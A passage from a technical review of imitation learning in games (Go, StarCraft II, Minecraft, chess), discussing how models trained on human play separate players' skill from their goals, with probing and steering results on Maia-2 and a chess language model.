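Carlson repeated the Matilda experiment in Go, with KataGo's human network in place of Maia-3 and KataGo's search in place of Stockfish. He trained pairs of models on identical data, giving the search results to only one model in each pair. On professional games, the search results reduced log loss by 1.8 per cent for 2014–15 and 2.2 per cent for 2025, a difference within the margin of error. Strong engines did not exist in 2014–15, so the search is unlikely to help only because today's professionals have memorised engine moves.

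For amateurs of 5 dan and above, the search results made no measurable difference. Carlson points out that he analysed amateurs and professionals differently, so this doesn't establish that professionals calculate and amateurs rely on instinct. For professionals he searched each of 16 candidate moves separately, while for amateurs he ran one search per position, which left about two thirds of the candidates without a score. He also notes that a real effect confined to a few sharp positions would not have shown up.

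The amateurs were surely trying to win as well. Their human network had already learned which moves people of their rank play, and those moves reflect whatever the players know about winning. An engine's scores can therefore fail to improve the predictions even when the player's goal matches the engine's. For professionals, the search results improved predictions only in positions where the player chose the same move as the search, and made them slightly worse in the others.

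### Estimating rank from moves

If a network can predict moves from a rank, one can also run the inference backwards and estimate a player's rank from the moves. Wu suggested a simple method on the forum. For each rank k, multiply the probabilities that the network gives to the moves the player made:

P(rank k | moves) ∝ π_k(a₁ | s₁) · π_k(a₂ | s₂) · …

If all ranks are equally likely beforehand, this is Bayes' rule. Small differences add up over many moves. If each of 100 moves is 3 per cent more likely at 3 dan than at 1 kyu, the odds in favour of 3 dan are 1.03 to the power of 100, or about 19 to 1. Wu cautioned that one might need to limit the influence of very surprising moves, because the network's probabilities for them may be unreliable.

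*Evaluating Go Game Records for Prediction of Player Attributes* (2015) used over 100,000 games from the Kiseido Go server to estimate players' ranks, with a typical error of 2.66 ranks. It relied mostly on which local patterns of stones each player made. Chen, Shih and Wu (2025), in *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, trained a network to score individual moves so that stronger players' moves receive higher scores on average.

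Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, combined those scores with the probabilities that KataGo's human network assigns to a player's moves at ten ranks, and with the points each move lost according to the main engine. They divided players into 11 groups, from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan, and identified the right group 80 per cent of the time from 10 games and 92 per cent from 20.

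Leaving out the points lost made no difference to these results, whereas leaving out the human network's probabilities lowered the 20-game accuracy from 92 to 86 per cent. So a player's choice of moves was informative beyond the number of points those moves lost. This fits poorly with the Boltzmann model, in which skill shows up only through how much value a player gives away. Kuboki and colleagues think the point losses were uninformative because they vary so much between games, and Chen and colleagues' scores may already contain much of the information in them.

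The 92 per cent figure also depends on drawing each set of games from many players in the same group. When Kuboki and colleagues used 15 games by a single player, accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for 15 games by a mixture of players. The single-player predictions were still within one group of the right answer 97 per cent of the time. Accuracy drops partly because a player near the edge of a group is easy to misplace. But two players may also reach the same rank through different strengths, one through good positional judgement and the other through accurate reading.

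This kind of inference would also work for goals if there were a separate policy for each goal. But training the network to distinguish ranks required games labelled with ranks, and Go servers don't record what a player was trying to do with a move. The servers don't guarantee that the ranks are accurate either. According to KataGo's documentation, the human records probably include players who deliberately hold a false rank and people secretly using AI.

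### AlphaStar Unplugged

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the level of the best human players in 2019 by learning first from human games and then by playing against versions of itself. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) tested how well an agent could play if it learned only from human games.

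Mathieu and colleagues started from nearly 5 million StarCraft games and kept those of players with a matchmaking rating (MMR) above 3500, the top 22 per cent. This left 1.4 million games, or 2.8 million episodes, one from each player's side of each game. Even the weakest players in the study are therefore better than most people who play StarCraft. They trained a network by behavioural cloning and gave it the MMR of the player whose actions it was learning to predict. When the network played, they set this input to the highest value so that it would play its best.

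The StarCraft paper states that changing the rating input controls the quality of play, but no experiment in the main text removes that input or compares different settings, so it is unclear how much of the agent's strength comes from it. The chess and Go studies provide better evidence that a network can learn what a rating means.

Another experiment varied the training data. The opponent was the strongest of the game's built-in bots that doesn't get unfair advantages.

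| Training data | Episodes | Win rate against the bot |
|---|---|---|
| All players above 3500 | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Only players above 6000 | 64,894 | 65% |
| Only wins by players above 6000 | 32,447 | 51% |
| All players, then fine-tuning on wins by players above 6200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

Mathieu and colleagues could do only one training run per row, so small differences may be due to chance, but a fall from 84 to 65 per cent is large. They attribute it to the smaller amount of data. The top players provide only 2.3 per cent of the episodes, and StarCraft allows about 10²⁶ different actions at each step, so a network trained on them alone meets many situations for which its training data contains no good example. In a separate test, training on a tenth of the full dataset worked almost as well as training on all of it, but performance fell considerably with less than that.

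Weaker players' games can fill these gaps because weaker players do much of what strong players do, such as gathering resources, constructing buildings in a workable order and sending units to the right places. They probably also get into more kinds of trouble, so their games provide examples of how to continue from a bad position, which are rare in a dataset of wins by top players. Fine-tuning, a shorter second phase of training on selected games, can then shift the network towards better choices without teaching it the basics again. All of this relies on the weaker players also trying to win. Their games would be much less useful if half of them had been pursuing a different goal.

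Fitting the players more closely did not always make the agent better. A version with an LSTM, a form of memory, predicted the recorded actions better than a version without memory, but it won only 70 per cent of its games against the bot, while the version without memory won 84 per cent. Reducing the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the cloned agent's win rate from 84 to 88 per cent without further training.

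### Telling the model to win

Mathieu and colleagues also tried giving the network the result of each game as an input during training, so that it could learn which actions went with a win and which with a loss. When it played, they always set the input to "win". This made no noticeable difference, and the agent "seemed to ignore" the input.

Bayes' rule shows why the effect might be small. The policy of players who go on to win is

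π(a | s, win) = π(a | s) · P(win | s, a) / P(win | s)

An average game contains about 1,250 recorded actions per player, and most of them barely change the chance of winning. If an action raises that chance from 50 to 51 per cent, knowing that the player won makes the action only 2 per cent more likely. The network can therefore predict actions almost as well without using the game's result.

Mathieu and colleagues attribute this to the unpredictability of opponents and to this method's inability to combine the good parts of different games into one better game. They add that winning is a poor guide to quality in this dataset, since the loser of a professional game would easily beat the winner of a game between two beginners. StarCraft pairs players with similar matchmaking ratings (MMR), so about half the episodes at every level are wins. MMR does differ between levels, which is a reason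 to expect the rating input to be more useful than the game's result.

Using the game's result as a reward worked better. In the offline actor-critic method, a second network first learns to predict the final result from each situation, given how people play. Training then starts from the cloned policy and makes an action more likely if the predicted result improves after it. Another method leaves the cloned policy unchanged and uses the predicted results to search ahead during play. Agents using these methods won 95 to 98 per cent of their games against the bot, compared with 88 per cent for the cloned agent at its best temperature. In matches among the agents, their Elo ratings were about 170 to 200 points higher than the cloned agent's, which corresponds to beating it roughly three times in four.

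A reward signal did not always help. Several standard methods did no better than cloning, and one never beat the bot. The successful methods first learned how people play and then made limited improvements. Like Allie in chess, they got the goal from the recorded results, not from the players' actions.

Mathieu and colleagues conclude that behavioural cloning is "ignorant about rewards" and learns "a smoothed version of all the policies that generated the dataset". The claim about rewards follows from how behavioural cloning works. The claim about smoothing is harder to assess, since the MMR input is meant to let the network distinguish players by skill. The fine-tuning result gives the smoothing claim some indirect support. If setting the MMR to its maximum already made the network play like its best demonstrators, further training on their wins should have added little, yet the win rate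 rose by 5 points. But the fine-tuning data consisted only of wins, and the agent trained for longer, so the rise isn't a clean measure of how much the MMR input failed to separate skill levels.

### Build orders as plans

The original AlphaStar (Vinyals et al., 2019) had an input that comes closer to a plan. A build order is the sequence in which a player makes buildings and units early in the game, and it commits the player to a strategy, such as an early attack or a slow build-up of the economy. For each human game, the researchers summarised the first 20 buildings and units the player made, along with the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared over the whole game. The network received this summary while learning to predict the player's actions. Later, when AlphaStar trained against itself, it often received a summary from a human game and a reward for following it, which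 kept it exploring the variety of human strategies instead of settling on a few.

A build order describes a player's plan, which MMR does not capture. Two players with the same rating may choose different build orders, and players of very different ratings may attempt the same one, with the weaker player building more slowly and losing more units. With both inputs, a researcher could hold the plan fixed and vary the skill, or the reverse.

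But the researchers took the summary from what the player ended up building. Someone who intended to build an air force, lost the necessary buildings to an early raid and switched to ground troops would have a summary full of ground troops. The summary reflects only what the player managed to carry out, including any mistakes along the way. It also doesn't show why the player chose that strategy, though the ultimate reason is usually fairly clear because nearly everyone wants to win.

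The same ambiguity matters for coaching. *Play Like Champions* (2026) learns a compressed description of how people play from StarCraft II replay statistics, and uses it to suggest improvements to players rather than to imitate them. A player who builds fewer workers than stronger players do could be making a mistake or planning an early attack, and useful advice depends on which it is.

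## What do imitators learn in Minecraft, where players want different things?

A StarCraft player who builds too few workers is still trying to win, but a Minecraft player may not be, and no rating measures how well people play Minecraft. The credits roll when a player kills a monster called the Ender Dragon, but players never have to fight it. *Game Mechanic Alignment Theory and Discovery* (2021) contrasts two hypothetical players, a builder and an adventurer who looks for fights. Neither wants to be hit, but the adventurer gets hit more often. An observer who treated hits as a measure of skill would underrate the adventurer, and one who treated them as a preference would wrongly conclude that the adventurer wants to be hit.

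A chess engine can measure how much a move hurts a player's chances of winning. In Minecraft, how much a player loses by walking past a diamond depends on what they wanted and whether they have the iron pickaxe needed to mine it.

### Video PreTraining

Chess sites store every move, but a Minecraft video doesn't show which keys the player pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model to infer these missing actions. They paid contractors to play while software recorded their keys and mouse, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train the model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. It got 90.6 per cent of key presses right on recordings it had not seen. They then collected about 270,000 hours of online video, kept the 70,000 hours that showed ordinary play without overlays, and used the model to label them with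 actions. They trained a policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

The labelling model's input includes what happened after each action, so it hardly needs to infer what the player was trying to do. The policy is given only the past, and Baker and colleagues say that it therefore "must learn to infer intent". They found that the labelling model needed roughly a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy.

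In a new world, with no instructions, the cloned policy chopped down trees, made planks, hunted animals, swam and took items from village chests. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour (players need these to make most tools), while the contractors made 5.44. Some of this shortfall probably came from the policy doing other things that players do in videos, rather than from a lack of skill, because further training on just the early-game videos from its original training set increased the rate 2.5-fold.

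Further training on gameplay from contractors who had ten minutes to build a house raised the policy's rate of making crafting tables 213-fold, and it began to make wooden and stone tools. If the starting rate was still 0.19 an hour, the policy now made about 40 tables an hour, far more than the contractors did. It may have learned the habit of making tables better than it learned what they are for.

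Baker and colleagues then added a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Starting from the policy with extra early-game training, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of ten-minute games, found diamonds in almost 20 per cent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Contractors with the same objective reached these milestones in 57, 15 and 12 per cent of games. An agent that started from random weights earned almost no reward. Much of the successful agent's skill came from cloning, but the researchers set its goal through the rewards, which they based on estimates of how much of each item a person would gather.

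The researchers also tried to learn goals from what players said. About 17,000 hours of the videos had captions, and players often announce what they are about to do. After training with the captions as an input, the policy travelled farther when prompted with "I'm going to explore" and gathered more seeds when told to collect them. But the researchers could not get it to hunt or pick flowers. It also often made a stone pickaxe when it had the materials for one, even if told to make a wooden one. In that case it followed what players usually do next instead of the instruction. Lack of skill doesn't explain this, since a policy that can make the better tool can presumably make the worse one.

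### Labelling play by its outcome

Another approach is to treat whatever a player achieved as the goal. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) picked random moments in recordings of play, each at most ten seconds after the previous one. A separate network turned the 16 frames at each moment into a goal vector, a list of numbers that summarises what they show, and this became the goal for all the frames leading up to that moment. They then trained VPT's policy further to raise the sum of log π(aₜ | sₜ, g), where aₜ is the player's action, sₜ includes the earlier frames and g is the goal vector. If a player had just collected dirt at the chosen moment, the preceding seconds became an example of how to collect dirt.

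The method, called hindsight relabelling, needs no captions or reward. Lifshitz and colleagues also trained a small network to translate typed instructions into goal vectors. With suitable instructions, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT did without a goal.

STEVE-1 still tended to ignore its goal and do what players usually do. Lifshitz and colleagues countered this with guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the goal makes to the policy:

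π_guided(a) ∝ π(a | s, g)^(1+λ) / π(a | s)^λ

This is proportional to π(a | s) · P(g | s, a)^(1+λ) by Bayes' rule, where P(g | s, a) is how often players reached g after taking action a. Suppose 80 players dig straight down and 8 of them find a diamond, while 20 dig a staircase and 6 of them find one. Digging straight down is more common in recordings labelled "diamond", by 8 to 6, although the staircase is three times as reliable. With λ = 1, the guided policy chooses the staircase 69 per cent of the time. In STEVE-1, guidance multiplied the amount of dirt collected by 7.5 and the amount of wood by 15. Guidance amplifies small effects of an action, which may be why goals worked here when telling a StarCraft network to win did not.

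### When the outcome was not the aim

Labelling a recording with its final state assumes that the demonstrator got what they wanted, and guidance can't correct the label if they didn't. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) shows that this labelling is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for ending at the goal and minus infinity for ending anywhere else. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of missing the goal is then proportional to exp(−∞), which is zero.

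Labelling each game by its final outcome can badly misrepresent what players wanted. Baker and colleagues' contractors were trying to make a diamond pickaxe and failed in 88 per cent of their games. Outcome labels would suggest that in most games the player wanted something else, such as to make an iron pickaxe or dig a hole. If 95 players fell into lava while looking for diamonds and five jumped in on purpose, outcome labels would present all 100 as demonstrations of how to get into lava.

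STEVE-1's ten-second limit makes such mistakes less likely, since few people collect dirt by accident just after setting out to do something else. But the goals it learns are then very short-term. Lifshitz and colleagues found that looking much further ahead made the agent worse, because a player's actions have less to do with an outcome that comes much later.

More than a quarter of STEVE-1's training frames came from VPT agents playing by themselves. The researchers switched between agents at random and sometimes turned them to face a random direction, but still relabelled the results as goals. STEVE-1 could learn from these frames how to bring about an outcome, but there was no player whose aims it could learn.

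*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) proposes keeping the original goal as well as the outcome, so that an agent also learns which actions failed to achieve that goal. This is possible when researchers set the goal, but ordinary recordings of human play don't include the player's goal.

Players' speech can sometimes reveal intentions that their actions don't. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) transcribed what people said while playing an open-world game for the first time, and used a language model to pick out the remarks that expressed a goal. One player, whose death would look like a mistake without the audio, said, "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die".

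### Inferring the goal from a whole clip

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GROOT*, inferred the goal from everything in a clip instead of its last moment. One network compresses the clip into a goal vector, and another predicts the player's actions from the vector and the frames so far. They give the example of a player who is holding an axe in front of a tree. Some players chop the tree down and others walk around it, so the vector can improve the prediction by recording which of these the player was doing. Training minimises

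−Σ log π(aₜ | s₁…ₜ, g) + KL(q(g | whole clip) ‖ p(g | beginning of clip))

with a weight on each term. The second term penalises the vector for containing more information than the start of the clip already provides, which discourages it from storing every key press.

A user can then give GROOT a video of the desired behaviour. Cai and colleagues made one clip of digging down and another of mining horizontally. Given these clips, GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts. STEVE-1 found none because it could not stay at the right depth. In human judges' comparisons across 30 tasks, GROOT scored 150 Elo points above STEVE-1 but well below experienced players.

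The training objective rewards any vector that helps predict actions, whether or not it represents what the player wanted. *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, illustrates this with a video of someone walking forward and mining a diamond. In a different cave, a policy that copies the movements may walk into lava, while one that has inferred the aim will go around it. A version trained without human labels was tested on a simulated robot arm that pushes coloured blocks. This version copied the arm's path in the video and ignored the blocks' colours and shapes, succeeding 10 per cent of the time. When half the training recordings had text descriptions, success rose to 76 per cent.

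In Minecraft, GROOT-2 also learned from labels on about 35 per cent of its recordings. Its success rate was 48 per cent on hunting tasks, compared with 28 per cent for the original GROOT, and 37 per cent on combat tasks, compared with 18 per cent. The original just repeated the attack action, whereas GROOT-2 followed the animals. A modest number of human descriptions evidently helps a model find the aim in a video, at least when the aim is as simple as these.

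The team also tried four Atari games, where the aim is always a high score. In three of them, the vectors that the model learned without labels fell into two groups, one for high-scoring play and one for low-scoring play. The part of the network meant to represent the goal therefore represented how well the player did. This makes sense because the vector stores whatever differences between recordings help to predict the actions, and when everyone has the same goal, skill is one of the main differences. In Minecraft, such a vector could mix what players want with how good they are at getting it.

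### Goals in words, judged by people

In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed four Minecraft tasks that they expected to be hard to express as a reward function. The tasks are to find a cave, to build a "beautiful waterfall" and photograph it, to put animals in a pen beside a village house, and to build a new house in the style of the village without harming the village. Human judges watch two attempts and choose the better one.

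The Minecraft demonstrators in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) all had the same stated goal for each task, as chess players do. *BEDD* provides 361 hours of their play and counts 95 per cent of the attempts as successful. An attempt counted if the player ended it deliberately instead of dying or running out of time, so the figure measures how often players were satisfied with the result or gave up.

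The same organisers reported the 2022 results in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023). The cloned agent is VPT trained further on the demonstrations. Scores are relative to the other players and agents compared, with 0 as the average.

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert player | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Second expert player | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
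| GoUp, the winning team | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| Cloned agent | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The cloned agent first learned from VPT's online videos, in which players pursued many different aims. Its final round of training used only people attempting the competition's tasks, yet it still did far worse than the human players, though better than random. GoUp's agent used trained networks to move around and recognise animals, caves and flat ground, but the team hand-coded the steps for building a house. Much of its lead therefore came from people who read the task description and worked out what it required.

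The third-place team, voggite, noticed that a few rare actions, such as pouring water, matter most, and gave them more weight in training. An average waterfall demonstration lasts 84 seconds, or nearly 1,700 frames, and pouring the water takes up very few of them. Ordinary behavioural cloning gives every frame equal weight, so it can predict a player's actions well overall but miss the one that reveals the most about the goal.

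These scores don't separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill. An agent that never builds a house could have been wandering about, as players often do, or trying to build and failing to place the blocks. Milani and colleagues say that the 2022 agents could all move around the world and differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently, which suggests that skill was a large part of the problem.

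### Game agents since 2025

VPT is now mostly a starting point or a baseline for other work, and newer agents play many games. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model by behavioural cloning on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games, extracting the players' actions automatically. In games the model had not seen, agents that started from it succeeded up to 52 per cent more often, in relative terms, than agents trained from scratch. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that learned from over 20,000 hours of game recordings and other data, and follows instructions in Minecraft and elsewhere. Both show that skills learned from mixed human play transfer widely. But an agent can fail a task by pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing the right one badly, so these results do not show whether the agents improved at identifying goals or at achieving them.

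Some recent work supplies the goal explicitly. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) pairs recordings from 21 commercial games with instructions at several time scales, so a dataset can describe both a player's current action and the longer plan it belongs to.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) uses two networks to play Minecraft. A planner trained on 3,000 hours of recordings generates a video of what should happen next, and a second network, using 140 hours of its own play, finds the key presses that would produce it. This separates deciding what to do from carrying it out, but a planner that learns from human videos can learn to predict a bad decision as readily as a good one, so the method doesn't separate people's aims from their mistakes.

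*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), from November, uses no new recordings of people. A program generates games that exercise particular skills, and scripted experts demonstrate them. The researchers reject games that an agent could complete while ignoring its instructions. Because they choose the goals themselves, they don't have to infer what a player is trying to do.

### Changing the goal without changing the skill

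Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, come closest to separating wanting something from being able to get it. They freeze all the weights of GROOT or STEVE-1 and adjust only the goal vector. Starting from an ordinary instruction or video, they let the agent attempt a task about a hundred times and select the best and worst attempts, using human judgements or a reward such as the amount of wood collected. They then change the vector to make the actions in the best attempts more likely relative to those in the worst.

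Across 17 Minecraft tasks, this improved GROOT's results by an average of 72.0 per cent and STEVE-1's by 81.6 per cent. The networks had learned no new skills, so they must already have been able to do better than they did with the original goal vectors. Failed attempts were important. On one task, GROOT initially succeeded 42.0 per cent of the time. Tuning the vector to imitate only the good attempts lowered this to 18.2 per cent, whereas contrasting them with the bad ones raised it to 57.2 per cent.

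The method also depends on what the model can already do. Zhao and colleagues explain that it needs at least a few successful attempts to learn from. STEVE-1 never succeeded at two of the tasks, before or after tuning. GROOT succeeded at the same two tasks 15.0 and 31.7 per cent of the time, and tuning raised these rates to 18.4 and 36.6 per cent.

Some of the skill may be in the vector along with the goal, rather than all of it in the frozen weights. In Atari, GROOT's vectors also reflected how well someone had played, so tuning may partly move the vector from "chop wood" towards "chop wood as a good player would". One could test this by tuning the vector on one task and checking whether the same change improves the agent's performance on unrelated tasks. If it did, the change would probably have more to do with skill than with the goal.

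## Does a model imitating a weak player keep what strong players know?

Tuning GROOT's goal vector in Minecraft showed that the frozen network could do better than it usually did. Similarly, Jiao and colleagues found in *Playing Dumb* that when the chess model Maia-2 imitates a weak player, its internal state still contains most of the information needed to find a better move. This finding is about what the network represents, and inferring what weak players were trying to do takes further argument.

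### Positions where the rating decides the move

Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 rating settings, always giving both players the same rating. They kept the 2.28 million positions in which the model's top choice was wrong at low ratings, changed to Stockfish's best move at some higher rating and never changed back. Their dataset consists of the roughly 1.15 million of these in which the choice at the lowest setting was a blunder. In every one, the same weights produce a blunder when the rating is below 1100 and the best move when it is 2000 or more.

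If Maia-2 represented less about a position at low ratings, relevant facts should be harder to read from its internal state. Jiao and colleagues chose 172 yes-or-no facts that a program can compute from the current board. Threats to pieces on particular squares account for 128 of them, such as whether the player to move has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, exposed kings and control of open files. The facts are relevant to the blunders, since in 93.6 per cent of the positions the high-rated choice deals with at least one that the low-rated choice does not.

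Jiao and colleagues trained a linear probe for each fact at each rating, using up to 5,000 positions where the fact was true and the same number where it was false, so guessing would be right half the time. They did this separately for the network's two attention blocks, the layers where the rating enters. The probes were right 96.0 per cent of the time after the first block and 95.9 per cent after the second. For a typical fact, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points.

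A probe trained at one rating also worked at the others, with an average accuracy of about 95.5 per cent. Accuracy dropped most, to about 93 per cent, for probes trained at the highest rating and applied to states from the lowest. So the internal state shifts with the rating, but the shift hardly affects how the model encodes these facts.

Maia-2's design probably accounts for part of this stability. The layers before the attention blocks have the same output at every rating, and the attention blocks add to this output instead of replacing it. *Maia-2* explains that the model also learned to predict which moves are legal and which piece the person moved. Legal moves don't depend on rating, so this part of the training favours an accurate representation of the board at every level. A network with a different design might lose more.

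A probe may also compute an answer itself from simpler information. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) checked for this using sums that a language model got wrong. Probes could recover the correct sum's first digit only from deeper layers, although the two numbers being added were already readable at an early layer. If the probes had been doing the addition, the early layer would have been enough. The paper cautions that this doesn't fully establish a clean representation of the correct answer. Jiao and colleagues' linear probes are too simple to compute much themselves, but they show only that information is available, not whether the network uses it to choose a move.

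### Getting the better move out of a low-rated state

Maia-2's last layer turns the internal state into a score for every move:

scores = W · z + b

Here z is a list of 1,024 numbers that depends on the position and the rating, while W and b are the same at every rating. Jiao and colleagues froze everything that produces z and retrained only the output layer, W and b, which makes up 8.2 per cent of the network's parameters. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 facts that had enough suitable positions, always with the best move as the target.

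They also tried steering, which changes the model's internal state without changing the output layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the state down into thousands of features of which only a few are active at once, to find the features most closely associated with each fact. They then amplified those features and, as a control, amplified randomly chosen features in the same way.

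The table gives the share of test positions in which the network's top choice was the best move.

| Rating setting | Original | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
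| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The steep rise in the "Original" column results from how Jiao and colleagues chose the positions, but the effect of retraining does not. At the ratings where the original network still chose wrongly, 52.5 per cent of its moves were blunders, and retraining reduced this to 8.0 per cent. The share of moves that failed to deal with the relevant threat or other fact fell from 93.7 to 4.1 per cent.

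Jiao and colleagues trained another set of layers using only states from the highest rating, to rule out the possibility that the earlier layers had simply learned a special correction for low-rated states. At ratings below 1200, the second set found the best move 80.0 per cent of the time, almost as often as the layers trained on all ratings.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one number in z represents a threat to the player's knight and another represents a pawn the player could take. The first is 1 at every rating, while the second is 3 at a low rating and 0 at a high one. The original layer scores saving the knight at twice the first number and taking the pawn at the second number, so the model takes the pawn at the low rating, by 3 to 2, and saves the knight at the high rating, by 2 to 0. A probe finds the threat equally well at both ratings. With a new layer that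 scores saving the knight at four times the first number, the model saves the knight at both ratings.

The 82.8 per cent figure overstates how much strong play the low-rated state contains. Jiao and colleagues trained and tested each layer only on positions where the best move deals with that layer's fact. This is like solving a page of puzzles headed "save the attacked piece", which is easier than noticing during a game that a piece needs saving. To play a game with the 71 layers, someone would first have to know which one to use in each position. Some layers could also improve without using the internal state much. If the fact is a poorly defended enemy piece on d5, a layer can gain accuracy just by favouring captures on d5.

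Steering has a similar weakness, because the researchers chose which features to amplify for each position and tuned how many to amplify and how strongly. But random features barely helped, and the accuracy of the original probes changed by less than a percentage point. Jiao and colleagues conclude that Maia-2 keeps the knowledge they measured and uses it differently at different ratings, but they don't claim this is the only way rating affects its play.

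### Why overall evaluation fades at low ratings

*Maia-2* had already reported some probes in 2024, with results that at first seem to conflict with those in *Playing Dumb*. On 500,000 random Lichess positions, Stockfish's overall evaluation was harder to read from the model's internal state at low ratings than at high ones, and harder after the attention blocks than before them. Two simple facts, whether the player had both bishops and whether they could capture the opponent's queen, were equally readable at every rating, which matches how simple facts behaved in *Playing Dumb*.

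The difference makes sense because the internal state that determines Maia-2's moves also has to predict the results of real games. A two-pawn advantage usually decides a game between strong players, but weak players often lose it, so their results depend less on Stockfish's evaluation and more on who makes the last big mistake. An internal state that predicts weak players' results well should therefore resemble Stockfish's evaluation less closely. By contrast, whether a player has two bishops depends only on the position, whatever the players' ratings.

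The two studies also measured different things. A yes-or-no probe can give the same answer despite a lot of noise. For the evaluation, *Maia-2* reports how much of the variation in a continuous number the probe explains, and even a small loss of precision can lower that figure.

When Maia-2 imitates a weak player, it seems to keep the facts about the board while its assessment of the position moves away from an engine's. This may be part of what Jiao and colleagues mean by using the same knowledge differently, since an evaluation depends largely on how much weight each fact gets. Their 172 facts also leave out anything that requires looking ahead. Jiao and colleagues leave plans over several moves and long-term positional judgement to future work, and strong players presumably know a good deal about these that weak players don't.

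### From threats to aims

The standard for a better move came from outside the network. Stockfish helped select the positions, and the retrained layers learned to output its best moves. Their success therefore doesn't show that the imitated player wanted to save the knight, or that the network recorded this wish along with the mistake. One could freeze the same internal states and train a new output layer to leave pieces where the opponent can take them, as a good antichess player would. If the state represents which pieces are under attack, that layer would probably succeed too, because a player needs this information whether trying to win or to lose on purpose.

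Jiao and colleagues also tested whether the layers had learned something general about playing well. They applied each layer to positions chosen for the other facts. On average, these mismatched layers found the best move less often than the original layer did, in every rating band except the lowest. A layer that had learned a general switch for trying to win should have helped on these positions too. The test doesn't rule out such a switch, because narrow training may also produce quirks that make a layer less accurate on other positions, such as always focusing on one square.

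Maia-2's rating input is the closest thing to a general switch between weak and strong play. Raising it from the lowest to the highest setting turns every blunder in the dataset into the best move. But the input represents how players of different strengths move, and those players all happened to be trying to win. If the model were trained on antichess games, where players try to lose their pieces, raising the rating would make it better at losing them.

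The probes don't show what weak players saw either, since Maia-2 also learned from strong players' games. Maia's original network for players rated 1100 learned only from weak players' games, so running the same probes on it would show how much a network can learn about threats from weak play alone. Even that would not settle what the players saw, since a network might need to represent a threat to predict that they will overlook it.

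### A skill variable that nobody supplied

Maia-2 receives the rating as an input. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written out as text, without giving them ratings or the rules of chess. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, still made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time, and linear probes could read the contents of each square from its internal state with 99.6 per cent accuracy.

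Karvonen then tested whether the model represented the players' skill. A probe on the larger model's internal state classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights reached 69.3 per cent, so some of this information is easy to get from the moves without training the network. The trained model's higher score suggests that it had learned to estimate skill because this helped it predict the next move.

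To check whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's internal states over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak players, then subtracted the weak-player average from the strong-player average. Adding this skill vector to the model's internal state should make it play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the reverse. He tested this in games against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated roughly 1300, counting a draw as half a win.

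| Start of the game | Skill vector subtracted | Unchanged | Skill vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

After a normal start, adding the vector made little difference, perhaps because the model was already playing about as well as it could. After 20 random moves, adding it multiplied the score by 2.6. Karvonen's explanation is that the model treats random moves as a sign of weak players and continues the game as weak players would. In a separate test, the skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 randomly started games as weak play.

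This is a clear case of a model playing below its ability. It also illustrates the difference between inferring skill and inferring intention. A random number generator made those 20 moves, not a weak player, and it wasn't trying to win. The model had learned to treat strange moves as a sign of low skill because low skill is their usual cause on Lichess. It would probably respond the same way to someone losing on purpose.

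Skill varied widely in the training data but the goal hardly varied, as in the Atari games where GROOT's vectors recorded skill, so estimating the goal would not have helped prediction. If half of the games had been unlabeled antichess, the model would presumably have had to infer which game the players were playing.

Karvonen also found that the skill probe was most accurate at the model's final layer, while the board could be read most accurately from earlier layers. He suggests that the model estimates skill while it works out the board and the possible moves, then uses that estimate to help select a move. This agrees with Jiao and colleagues' account of Maia-2, although the two networks have different designs and receive different inputs.

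### Language models that play novices

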